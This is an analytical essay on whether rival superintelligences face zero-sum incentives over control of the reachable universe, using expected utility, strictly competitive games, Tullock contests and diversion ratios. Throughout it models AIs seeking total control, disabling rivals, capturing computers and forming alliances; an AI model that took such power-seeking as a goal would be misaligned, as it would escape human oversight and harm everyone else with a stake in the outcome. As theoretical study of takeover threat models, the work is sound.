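# Do rival superintelligences have zero-sum incentives over who gains control?

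## The claim and the concepts it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, persuasion and designing new technology. Writers on the long-run future often imagine several possible superintelligences with different goals, only one of which can end up in charge. It is natural to see them as pure rivals, so that whatever improves one's prospects must worsen another's. If so, no bargain between them could benefit both sides.

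Suppose there are two AIs, one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and one that wants only to make as many thumbtacks as possible. Suppose also that one of them will gain control of the reachable universe, which is everything a spacecraft leaving Earth could ever reach. Control means the power to decide how to use those resources, with no rival able to prevent it. A candidate is any AI, or humanity, that could gain control, and its chance of control, p, is the probability that it does. "Nobody" is the outcome in which no candidate gains control.

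If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI are the only candidates for control and one of them is certain to win, their chances add up to 1. If each starts with a chance of 0.5, anything that raises the paperclip AI's chance to 0.6 lowers the thumbtack AI's to 0.4. Neither AI has any use for the other's product, so one AI's gain looks like an equal loss for its rival. The short form of the claim, "Making one more likely makes another less likely", comes from a discussion on the online forum LessWrong.

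### Why some authors expect one winner

Control is closely related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, or a population whose members all hold the same values. Several singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

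Bostrom expects a singleton mainly because an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, and surveillance and other security technologies might then keep the singleton in place forever. He also pointed to the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. But he noted that cryptography could make some kinds of central control harder. He called the matter an open question and thought the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not". The historical trend only weakly supports the paperclip story in particular, since a federation that grew by agreement would count as a singleton while still serving many goals.

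A more explicit argument comes from the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who modelled the race between a first AI and a second one in a draft paper. The first AI has a reason to disable every potential rival as soon as it can, because a rival might later block its plans. The second AI has a reason to prepare a defence. Three durations then settle the result: how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far the second AI lags behind the first. A single winner emerges when

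attack time < lag + defence time.

The inequality favours the leader, because the follower has to make up its lag as well as match the attacker's speed. If attack time averages 6 units, defence time 3 and lag 60, with modest uncertainty about each, a single winner is almost certain. If attack time averages 30, defence time 3 and lag 15, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.003. So the model can give almost any answer, depending on the durations chosen. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favoured values that lead to one winner, partly because work on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. They also observed that the lag shrinks as more groups build advanced AI, which makes a single winner less likely. The model also assumes that the first AI will attack, and the inequality has no term for a deal.

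*Paths to singleton* gives two reasons why the strong do not take everything from the weak today. Conquest uses up a lot of resources, and a person's most valuable asset is often their ability to work, much of which enslavement destroys. These obstacles may not apply to AIs. A much stronger AI might conquer its rivals using few resources, and it could copy itself onto the captured computers and use them as well as their old owner did. The essay also assumes that a world of many powers can turn into a singleton but that a singleton never turns back. Much of the conclusion depends on this assumption, because if the change is irreversible and has some lasting chance of happening each century, a single winner becomes almost inevitable given enough time.

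None of this establishes that there will be one winner. It does make the assumption reasonable enough to reason from.

### Why control could outweigh everything else

An AI might care about many things besides control, such as the computers it already runs on or the terms on which it trades with people. The argument for ignoring these other things starts from the observation that resources help with almost any goal. *Paths to singleton* assumes that any agent with goals will seek more resources to pursue them and will try to remove threats to them. Control would give the agent the most resources and the most protection from threats that it could have.

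Suppose the paperclip AI could make 10⁹ paperclips with what it safely owns now, and 10³⁰ if it controlled the reachable universe. Raising its chance of control by one in a trillion then adds 10¹⁸ paperclips on average, a billion times what it could make with its present holdings. An AI with these goals would therefore give up nearly anything for a tiny increase in that chance.

The argument depends on each AI valuing additional resources at the same rate, however many it already has. An AI that wanted only ten paperclips would have little use for distant galaxies, except perhaps to protect those paperclips. But for the paperclip and thumbtack AIs as described, the chance of gaining control is almost the only thing that matters.

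### Expected utility

Talk of what something is worth "on average" needs a more exact form. Decision theorists assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent chooses act A.

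The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would yield 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to show how large one gap in preference is compared with another, as well as the order of the outcomes.

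What they do not carry is a fixed zero or a fixed unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to make the point. Someone who likes Bangkok exactly as much as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam can have utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 describe the same preferences equally well. In general, one may replace any utility function u by

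u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero,

and every choice stays the same, much as a temperature is the same in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

We can set the paperclip AI's utility at 1 if it gains control and 0 if the thumbtack AI does. If the paperclip AI gains control with probability p, its expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A scale from −20 to 100 would give 120p − 20 and lead to the same decisions.

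Each agent's utility scale is arbitrary, so a utility of 1 for one agent has no fixed relation to a utility of 1 for another, and adding the two is meaningless without a further assumption about how to compare them. Yet "zero-sum" appears to describe such a sum.

### Zero-sum, strictly competitive and positive-sum games

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player chooses a strategy and the combination of strategies determines each player's payoff, or how well that player does. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of strategies, so, as Bacharach (2018) writes in *Zero-Sum Games*, "there is nothing for them to cooperate about".

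Suppose the paperclip AI attacks one of two gates and the thumbtack AI can guard only one. The paperclip AI gains control if it attacks the unguarded gate, and otherwise the thumbtack AI does. Each AI gets +1 if it gains control and −1 if its rival does. Each cell lists the paperclip AI's payoff first.

| | Thumbtack AI guards north | Thumbtack AI guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI attacks north | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
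| Paperclip AI attacks south | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* uses matching pennies, a game with the same structure, to show that the total need not be zero. If control scores 1 and defeat scores 0, the players' scores add up to 1 in every outcome. If the paperclip AI's scores are then multiplied by 100, the total is 100 when it wins and 1 when it loses. The game is still the same, because neither player would act differently. A game is therefore zero-sum if some permissible rescaling of the utilities makes the total constant, and "constant-sum" means the same thing. On a graph with one player's utility on each axis, the outcomes of such a game all lie on a single downward-sloping line.

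The essay also distinguishes this meaning from the everyday one, which concerns resources. People call theft or an election zero-sum because property or power passes from one person to another without any more being created. Control is zero-sum in this sense, since there is only one universe to control, but it does not follow that the rivals' utilities are zero-sum too.

A strictly competitive game is a two-player game in which any change of strategies that makes one player better off makes the other worse off. The definition doesn't involve adding the players' utilities together, so it doesn't require comparing them. In the next table, an attack on the weak north gate succeeds 40% of the time even when the thumbtack AI guards it. The paperclip AI's utilities run from 0 to 10 and the thumbtack AI's from 0 to 5.

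| | Thumbtack AI guards north | Thumbtack AI guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI attacks north | 4, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Paperclip AI attacks south | 10, 0 | 0, 5 |

The totals are 7, 10, 10 and 5, so the game doesn't look zero-sum, but doubling the thumbtack AI's numbers makes every cell add up to 10. Game theorists had long asserted that all strictly competitive games are, like this one, zero-sum games with the payoffs on different scales. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found no proof in the literature, so they supplied one for games with finitely many moves in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) extended the result to a much wider class in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*.

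Both proofs require the players' interests to stay opposed when they choose their moves at random, and Khan and colleagues warned that opposition between the fixed moves does not guarantee this. Suppose the top-left cell of the table were 4, 4 instead of 4, 3. The two AIs would still rank the cells in exactly opposite orders. But if the thumbtack AI guards south while the paperclip AI attacks north with a probability of 0.35 and south otherwise, their expected utilities are 3.5 and 3.25, and both would do better in the top-left cell. An agreed division of the universe might have values like these.

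"Positive-sum" is the loosest of the three terms. It ordinarily means that total gains exceed total losses, even if some people lose. The post *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* gives the example of one person who receives $5 while another loses $2. Dollar amounts can be added, but the sum of two players' utilities depends on how each is scaled. The part of the idea that doesn't depend on scale is that some available outcome is better for both players than another.

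A shared danger, such as a disaster that could destroy both AIs before either gains control, produces a game of this kind. Each AI's payoff is its chance of gaining control. Helping to prevent the disaster uses resources, so an AI that helps alone falls behind its rival.

| | Thumbtack AI helps | Thumbtack AI does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI helps | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Paperclip AI does not help | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 |

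If neither helps, each has a 0.1 chance of winning, and there is a 0.8 chance that nobody wins. If both help, each has a 0.5 chance. The AIs still want incompatible things, and each would rather win than see the other win, but both prefer the outcome where both help to the one where neither does.

### What has to add up and what does not

In every cell of the last table the probabilities add up to one, once nobody's share is included. The game is still not zero-sum. To see what makes the difference, add the two AIs' expected utilities, after multiplying the thumbtack AI's by any positive number k to allow for rescaling:

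EU(paperclip AI) + k × EU(thumbtack AI) = Σ P(o) × [U(paperclip AI, o) + k × U(thumbtack AI, o)]

The bracket is the combined value of a single outcome. If some k makes the bracket equal for all outcomes, the total on the left is the same whatever the probabilities are, and one AI can gain only what the other loses. If the disaster is possible, the bracket equals 1 when the paperclip AI wins, k when the thumbtack AI wins and 0 when nobody wins. No positive k makes those three numbers equal, so both AIs can benefit if it becomes less likely that nobody wins.

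The claim that rivals can gain only at each other's expense needs two premises. The first is that the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to one, which is true whoever the rivals are. The second is that the values the rivals place on an outcome add up to the same total for every outcome, and this need not be true.

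## Two candidates and one winner: when the claim holds exactly

Suppose the paperclip AI, A, has a 60% chance of gaining control and the thumbtack AI, B, has a 40% chance. One of them is certain to win, and each prefers its own victory to its rival's. Under these assumptions, the contest between them is zero-sum, which a few lines of algebra can prove.

### The proof

Let A's utility be a₁ if A wins and a₀ if B wins, with a₁ greater than a₀. Let B's utility be b₁ if B wins and b₀ if A wins, with b₁ greater than b₀. If p is A's chance of control, then

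EU(A) = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀ = a₀ + p × (a₁ − a₀)

EU(B) = (1 − p) × b₁ + p × b₀ = b₀ + (1 − p) × (b₁ − b₀)

We can rescale each AI's utilities so that defeat is worth 0 and victory is worth 1. A's expected utility is then p and B's is 1 − p, so they start at 0.6 and 0.4. An action that changes p by d changes A's expected utility by d and B's by −d, so no action can help both.

The same holds for gambles. If a coin toss would either raise p by 0.2 or lower it by 0.1, each AI values it the same as a certain rise of 0.05, so A wants the toss and B does not.

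The conflict doesn't depend on how strongly each AI prefers its own victory. Suppose A assigns a utility of 100 to its own victory and 99 to B's, so it hardly minds losing. A would still accept any increase in p that required no sacrifice, and B would still object. The strength of the preference matters only when an AI must weigh defeat against a third outcome or against something it would have to give up to improve its odds.

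The complexity of the struggle doesn't matter either. The AIs might scheme for years, but each pair of strategies leads to some value of p, and that value fixes both payoffs. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) models tennis the same way. A point may last many strokes, but either the server or the receiver wins it. The model includes only whether the server aims left or right and which side the receiver guesses, and each player's payoff is the probability of eventually winning the point. If the server's probability is p, the receiver's is 1 − p.

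### The theorem of Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou

A game with two outcomes is zero-sum if the players rank them in opposite orders. When there are more outcomes, the sizes of the gaps between each player's payoffs also matter, and the theorem in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* gives the exact requirement.

A mixed strategy is a plan that picks among a player's moves with set probabilities. In a strictly competitive game, as Adler and colleagues define it, any change of mixed strategies that alters one player's expected payoff moves the other's in the opposite direction. They proved that in any such game with finitely many moves, the players' utilities satisfy

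U(B) = −λ × U(A) + μ, with λ greater than zero,

in every cell of the payoff table. B's utility is A's turned upside down, apart from the choice of unit and zero. Conversely, any game whose payoffs satisfy the equation is strictly competitive.

One of their two proofs goes roughly as follows. Rescale each player's scores so that its best cell is 1 and its worst is 0. A's best cell must be B's worst, or else a switch between cells could benefit both. It remains to show that the two scores add up to 1 in every cell, as they would in a zero-sum game. Suppose they don't, and pick the cell where the total is furthest from 1. By mixing their moves, the players can slide gradually from A's best cell to A's worst, and at some point A's expected score equals its score in the chosen cell. B's expected score must then equal B's score in that cell too, because a change that affected only B would break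 strict competition. So the mixture's expected total is as far from 1 as the chosen cell's. But that expected total is an average over cells, including at least one whose total is exactly 1, so it must be closer to 1 than the chosen cell's. This is a contradiction, so the scores add up to 1 in every cell.

Adler and colleagues also distinguish their result from an easier one. If two players rank all possible lotteries over the outcomes in opposite orders, it follows quickly that their utilities are opposite. The theorem requires opposite rankings only over the smaller set of lotteries that players can produce by choosing independently, which is more realistic for two AIs that do not coordinate. The AIs might also choose along a continuous scale, such as the share of computing power to devote to attack. Khan and colleagues credit Raimondo (2023) with a proof for the case where each player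 picks a number from an interval and utilities vary continuously.

The zero-sum requirement is harder to meet when there are more than two outcomes, as chess shows. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) distinguishes "win or lose" games, with only the payoffs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), from "chess-like" games, which add a draw at (0, 0). Both kinds are zero-sum, but chess-like games are zero-sum only because each player values a draw exactly halfway between winning and losing. If both players valued a draw slightly more than that, they would both prefer a certain draw to an even chance of winning or losing.

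### Minimax play, promises and information

In a zero-sum game, each player can guarantee a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Suppose the weak north gate in the earlier game now falls only one time in three when B guards it.

If A attacks north with a probability of 0.6 and south otherwise, its chance of control is

- 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 if B guards north, and
- 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 if B guards south.

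B can likewise hold A to 0.6 by guarding north with probability 0.6. These are minimax strategies, in which each player minimises the most its opponent can achieve. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, meaning that one player can guarantee itself that much and the other can stop it from getting more. Neither AI needs to guess what the other is thinking. A could even publish its probabilities, as long as it kept its choice of gate secret.

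The economist Robert Aumann, quoted in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, considered two-player zero-sum games one of the few areas of social science with a fairly sharp and unique prediction. People follow it imperfectly. In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, O'Neill (1987) had subjects play a game whose solution did not depend on how much they valued the money. Their average frequencies of moves and wins were almost exactly as predicted, but individual subjects varied too much to fit the theory. Walker and Wooders studied professional tennis players, dividing ten major matches into 40 contests by who was serving and from which side of the court. In theory a server should win equally often in both directions, since otherwise the server would gain by using the better direction more. The data contradicted this at the 5% significance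 level in only one of the 40 contests, and chance alone would produce about two. However, the players switched direction too often for their choices to be random. The theory therefore describes skilled and motivated competitors fairly well, though tennis players are only weak evidence about superintelligences.

Promises about how to conduct such a contest are useless. Suppose A promises not to attack the north gate. If B believes it and guards south, A can break its word, attack north and win for certain. If the promise were binding, B would guard south and A would be certain to lose, so A would never agree to bind itself. No such promise can appeal to both AIs, because it can only change p. A promise to make some thumbtacks after winning would be different, because it would add an outcome that is neither AI's complete victory.

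Sharing information fails for a similar reason. Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and commit nobody to anything. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and is applying to a company with two jobs. If each job suits a different level of ability and Sally wants the one that suits her, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from what she says. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, the company can still learn roughly how able she is, but less precisely as her interests diverge further from its own.

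The two AIs are at the far end of this range because their interests are completely opposed. Suppose A knows which gate is weak and B does not. B would do better to ignore any statement that led it to defend the gates worse, and A would not make a statement that led B to defend them better. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) states the general result. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium with cheap talk gives both sides the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.) Wolitzky adds that the result can fail when the two sides rank the outcomes in opposite orders but the gaps between them do not match. That exception does not apply to A and B, because two outcomes have only one gap between them. Hard evidence, unlike talk, could change B's mind, but A would lose whatever B gained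 from seeing it.

### What the proof requires

The proof uses four conditions.

- There are only two outcomes, A's victory and B's. A disaster that leaves nobody in control, or a third candidate, would let both chances rise together.
- The AIs rank the two outcomes in opposite orders. If B for some reason preferred A's victory, both would want p to rise.
- They share the same estimate of how each action changes p. If each expected the same upgrade to favour itself, both could welcome it.
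- Their actions affect nothing they care about except p.

The last condition is never strictly true of anything that owns computers or needs electricity. The argument for it is that control outweighs everything else, but even if that is right, the other effects are small rather than zero.

### When control is the dominant stake

Suppose an action, such as repairing a power grid that both AIs use, gives each AI a side benefit of 0.01 on the scale where victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. If the action also changes A's chance of control by d, A's total gain is 0.01 + d and B's is 0.01 − d.

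| Change in A's chance, d | A's gain | B's gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | A refuses |
| 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 | Both accept |
| +0.005 | +0.015 | +0.005 | Both accept |
| +0.01 | +0.02 | 0 | B is indifferent |
| +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 | B refuses |

Control is by far the largest thing at stake in every row, since the side benefit is only a hundredth of it. B nevertheless accepts a rise of 0.005 in its rival's chance, because the repair is worth more to B than the chance it gives up. It refuses a rise of 0.02. In general, if the side benefits are s(A) and s(B), both AIs gain when

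−s(A) < d < s(B).

The more control matters relative to everything else, the narrower this window gets. Suppose joint projects would shift p by between −0.05 and +0.05, with every value equally likely. A side benefit of 0.01 makes a fifth of the projects acceptable to both AIs, and a side benefit of 0.001 makes only a fiftieth acceptable. With the earlier figures of 10⁹ paperclips now and 10³⁰ with control, doubling its present output would be worth only about 10⁻²¹ to A on this scale, so hardly any project would happen to be acceptable to both AIs.

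But the AIs don't have to rely on luck if they can adjust the terms. Take the project that raises A's chance by 0.02. If A also handed over some computers, and this lowered A's chance by 0.015, the net rise would be 0.005 and both would accept. B objected to the lopsided effect on p, not to the repair itself. As long as the side benefits add up to more than zero, some adjustment of this kind works in principle, but it has to be precise when those benefits are small. If they were 10⁻²¹, a tiny disagreement about how a project affects p would be enough to stop it. Dominance therefore reduces the scope for cooperation without eliminating it, and it favours projects that both sides can see are symmetrical.

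In a related debate, some scholars of international relations hold that states often refuse deals that would benefit both sides, for fear that the other side will benefit more. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, considered contests in which "winning is more important than doing well". He found that concern about relative gains does impede cooperation between two states, but matters much less if their situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that the concern weakens as the number of states grows, but this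 is little help when there are only two rivals.

*Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) defines a class of games between zero-sum games and general ones, and solves them by breaking each into a sequence of zero-sum problems. That suggests treating a contest dominated by control as zero-sum to predict how the AIs would fight. But the zero-sum version is a poor guide to whether they would repair the grid, because it leaves out the benefit that makes the repair worthwhile.

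### Opposition at the margin

Two AIs that had already made every mutually beneficial deal would look like pure rivals, because any further change that helped one would hurt the other. Economists call such a position Pareto efficient. Almost any game has some Pareto efficient positions, even if it offers many chances for mutual gain, but in a zero-sum game every position is Pareto efficient, including those the players reach by mistake.

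*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) illustrates the opposition with two states dividing a dollar. No new division gives both of them more. But if neither gets anything until they agree, both prefer an even split, or even a 70-30 split, to no agreement. Someone who watched only the haggling over the last few cents would miss this shared gain, because at that stage one state loses whatever the other gains.

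The same pattern can occur within bargaining. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* describes John Nash's model of bargaining, in which each side commits to a threat before making its demands. Rational players reach a Pareto-efficient agreement whichever threats they choose, so changing a threat only moves the agreement to benefit one side and hurt the other. The choice of threats is therefore as adversarial as a zero-sum game, although both sides can still gain from the bargain as a whole.

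The shared danger from the previous section shows what can go wrong if the AIs treat the whole game as zero-sum when only part of it is. When both helped to prevent the disaster, each had a 0.5 chance of control. Their chances added up to 1, so any further shift in p would have hurt one of them, as in the contest between A and B. In a zero-sum game, minimizing the rival's chance also maximizes one's own, so an AI that took the whole game to be zero-sum could aim at either. If A aimed to minimize B's chance, it would refuse to help, because refusing cuts B's chance from 0.5 to 0.2 if B helps and from 0.4 to 0.1 if B does not. If B reasoned the same way, each would have a 0.1 chance of control instead of 0.5.

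## Three or more candidates: whose chance falls

Suppose a third AI, C, which wants only staples, joins the paperclip AI, A, and the thumbtack AI, B. A has a 50% chance of gaining control, B has 30% and C has 10%. The remaining 10% is the chance that a disaster leaves nobody in control. If A's chance rises to 51%, the other outcomes must become less likely by one percentage point in total, but B might lose all of that point, part of it or none of it.

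### The general formula

An action changes B's expected utility by

ΔEU(B) = Σ U(B, o) × ΔP(o), with Σ ΔP(o) = 0,

where U(B, o) is B's utility for outcome o and ΔP(o) is the change in that outcome's probability. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, derives the second equation for people choosing among products or ways to travel. It follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1, but it leaves open which of the other chances will fall when one rises.

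Let B's utility be 1 if it gains control itself and 0 if nobody does, and write v(A) and v(C) for its utilities if A or C gains control. Both are 0 if B cares only about thumbtacks and its rivals would never make any, but v(A) could be higher if A had some use for thumbtacks. The formula becomes

ΔEU(B) = ΔP(B) + v(A) × ΔP(A) + v(C) × ΔP(C).

If A's extra percentage point of probability comes entirely from B, B's expected utility changes by 0.01 × (v(A) − 1), which is a loss unless B likes A's victory at least as much as its own. If the point comes entirely from C, the change is 0.01 × (v(A) − v(C)), so B gains if it prefers A's victory to C's. If the point comes entirely from the chance that nobody gains control, the change is 0.01 × v(A), so B gains if it prefers A's control to nobody's.

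### Diversion ratios

Similarly, regulators who review mergers want to know which products lose sales when a competing product gains them, because a merger between two firms that take many customers from each other would end a lot of competition. Farrell and Shapiro (2010), in *Upward Pricing Pressure and Critical Loss Analysis*, define the diversion ratio from one product to another as the fraction of the sales the first product gains from a price cut that are taken from the second product.

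ten Kate and Niels (2014), in *The Diversion Story*, point out that economists have read the concept in two ways. Some count the customers who switch from one product to the other, and some compare the sales that one product gains with the sales that the other loses. The two can differ if customers buy different amounts. Probability avoids this problem, since a point lost by one outcome is always a point gained by others.

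Let D(B), D(C) and D(nobody) be the fractions of A's gain that come from B, from C and from nobody. They add up to 1. B then gains from A's rise if

v(A) > D(B) + D(C) × v(C).

The right-hand side is the value B places on the outcomes that A's gain makes less likely. When A and B were the only possible winners, D(B) was 1, so B could benefit from A's gain only if it preferred A's victory to its own.

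### The Tullock contest function

To put numbers on these ratios, we need a model of how the candidates' chances depend on what they do. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple one in 1980, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes it as arguably the most popular model of winner-take-all contests. Each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

p(i) = e(i) / T

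where e(i) is contestant i's effort and T is the sum of all the efforts. Effort here could mean computing power, research or weapons. Let A, B and C contribute 50, 30 and 10 units, and treat the disaster as another 10 units that work for no one. The total is 100, so the shares match the example.

Now suppose A increases its effort to 75 units and the others change nothing. The total rises to 125.

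| | A | B | C | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| After | 60% | 24% | 8% | 8% |

A's chance of gaining control rises by 10 percentage points, while B's falls by 6, C's by 2 and the chance that nobody gains control by 2. That is a fall of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 points for each point A gains.

The ratios are the same for an increase of any size. A's extra effort changes T but leaves the other efforts alone, so the other outcomes stay in the ratio 3:1:1 and share whatever probability A does not have. The diversion ratio for an outcome j is

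D(j) = p(j) / (1 − p(A)),

which gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for B and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for each of the other two. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, give the same formula for the plain logit model, a standard model of consumer choice.

B therefore gains from A's rise if

v(A) > 0.6 + 0.2 × v(C).

If C's control is worth nothing to B, B must value A's control at more than 0.6 times the value of its own. If v(C) is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.7, because A's gain now also reduces the chance of another outcome B values. The threshold falls if B considers C's control worse than nobody's, and it reaches 0 at v(C) = −3.

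The right-hand side is also B's expected utility if A fails. In that case, B has a 60% chance of winning, and C and nobody have 20% each. So B gains from A's rise exactly when it prefers a certain win for A to the gamble it would face if A failed. Weaker candidates have less to lose. C gains from A's rise if its value for A's control exceeds 0.2 plus 0.6 times its value for B's control. If C places no value on B's control, its threshold is 0.2, a third of the 0.6 that B would require if it placed no value on C's control.

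All this assumes that B and C do not respond. If they increased their own efforts, they would win back some of what they lost, and all three AIs would have put more into the contest.

### How A gains the point

The diversion ratios of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 apply when A increases its own effort and nothing else changes. If A instead captures computers from C, effort moves from C to A and the total stays at 100, so C loses every point that A gains and B's chance doesn't change. If A prevents the disaster, the total falls to 90, and the chances of A, B and C rise to 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%. B gains 0.6 points for every point that A gains, so its diversion ratio is −0.6.

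| How A gains one point | B | C | Nobody | B benefits if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases its own effort | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | v(A) > 0.6 + 0.2 × v(C) |
| Captures B's computers | −1 | 0 | 0 | v(A) > 1 |
| Captures C's computers | 0 | −1 | 0 | v(A) > v(C) |
| Prevents the disaster | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.8 | v(A) > −0.6 − 0.2 × v(C) |

If B places no value on either rival's control, it will oppose the first two actions, be indifferent to the third and welcome the fourth, even though A gains one point each time.

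The ratios also depend on what determines the chance that nobody wins. *Tournaments with a Standard* includes a version of its contest in which that chance falls exponentially as the contestants' total effort grows. This version might suit a case where control is so hard to achieve that all the candidates could fail. Suppose it starts from the same four chances, and the candidates share the probability that somebody wins in proportion to their efforts. If A then gains a percentage point through a little more effort, B's chance falls by about 0.42 points, C's by 0.14 and the chance that nobody wins by 0.44. B loses less because A's effort also makes it more likely that somebody wins.

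### When proportional diversion fails

In the basic model, which uses Tullock's formula, A's gain comes from the other outcomes in proportion to their chances. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) derives a more general version of the formula from two axioms. The first is that more effort always raises a contestant's chance, unless it is already certain to win. The second, Luce's choice axiom, is that for any group of contestants, a member's chance of winning equals the chance that someone in the group wins, multiplied by the chance that member would have in a contest within the group alone. Together the axioms imply that each contestant's chance is its share of a total, and that its contribution to the total can be any increasing function of its own effort. A's gain still comes from the other outcomes in proportion to their chances, whichever function is used.

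The second axiom is the doubtful one. In the usual counterexample, which Bierlaire discusses in *Nested logit models*, travellers are equally likely to go by car or by bus. If some buses are red and others blue, and the model treats them as separate options, the car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the colour of a bus gives drivers no reason to switch. Betancourt adds that the lower figure could be right if the second bus meant shorter waits or more seats.

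A near-copy of A, such as a later version of the same software, would raise the same problem. Suppose the copy is as capable as the original.

| | A | Copy of A | B | C | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 50% | – | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Copy adds another 50 units of effort | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Copy only divides A's chance | 25% | 25% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The contest function gives the second row, which is reasonable if the copy has its own computers. The third row is more reasonable if the copy runs on A's computers, relies on the same discoveries and can succeed only where A could have succeeded. B then has no reason to resist the copy, but A loses half its chance to the candidate most like itself. To avoid the mistake in consumer models, Betancourt suggests either leaving out options that are not distinct enough or using a model without the axiom. For a contest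 over control, one could estimate the chance that A or any of its copies wins, then divide that chance among them.

Proportionality can fail even without copies, because nobody knows in advance what kind of contest it will be. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and A does best if progress is fast.

| | A | B | C | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
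| Slow progress | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The averages are the same as before, and diversion is proportional within each row. With fast progress, B has no chance of control, so it loses nothing. With slow progress, B loses 0.75 points for each point A gains. If a little more effort would raise A's chance by the same amount in both cases, B loses 0.375 points on average for each point A gains, well below 0.6. Betancourt points out that averaging over several models usually destroys proportionality, even if each model has it. B could instead lose more than 0.6 if A and B tended to be strong in the same circumstances. Two rivals can therefore each have a large chance of control and still take little of the other's chance if they would win in different circumstances.

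Asking who would win if A disappeared may not reveal who loses when A gains one point. Conlon and Mortimer argue that markets have no single measure of diversion, because a price rise and the removal of a product affect different customers. Using data on car sales, they compared the effects of small price changes with buyers' second choices, meaning what people would do if their preferred car were unavailable. The second choices understated diversion to buying no car at all, the counterpart of "nobody", by around 30%. Small changes to their statistical model could also change the estimate of this diversion a great deal.

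Economists can watch customers switch products, but nobody has observed a contest for the reachable universe. Betancourt explains that no amount of data from a single set of options can reveal the pattern of substitution, so one would have to observe contests with different sets of candidates. Conlon and Mortimer mention that competition regulators are thought to assume proportional diversion when they have nothing better. That assumption is a reasonable default for control too, but any real information about how A would gain its advantage should override it.

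### Alliances in a constant-sum game

Suppose now that each AI cares only about its own control, and that none of them can do anything about the disaster. The three AIs' chances always add up to 0.9, so the game is constant-sum. With two players, that would rule out cooperation. With three, it only rules out changes that benefit all of them, and any two can still gain at the third's expense. If A and B capture C's computers and take half each, A rises to 55% and B to 35%. (If they destroyed the computers instead, 1.1 of C's 10 points would go to nobody.)

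In 1944, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed a simple game of this kind, the three-person majority game. Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, each receives 1/2 and the third pays 1. Otherwise nobody pays or receives anything. The payoffs always add up to zero, yet a player can win only by finding a partner. Once two players have agreed to name each other, neither can do better by naming the third, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

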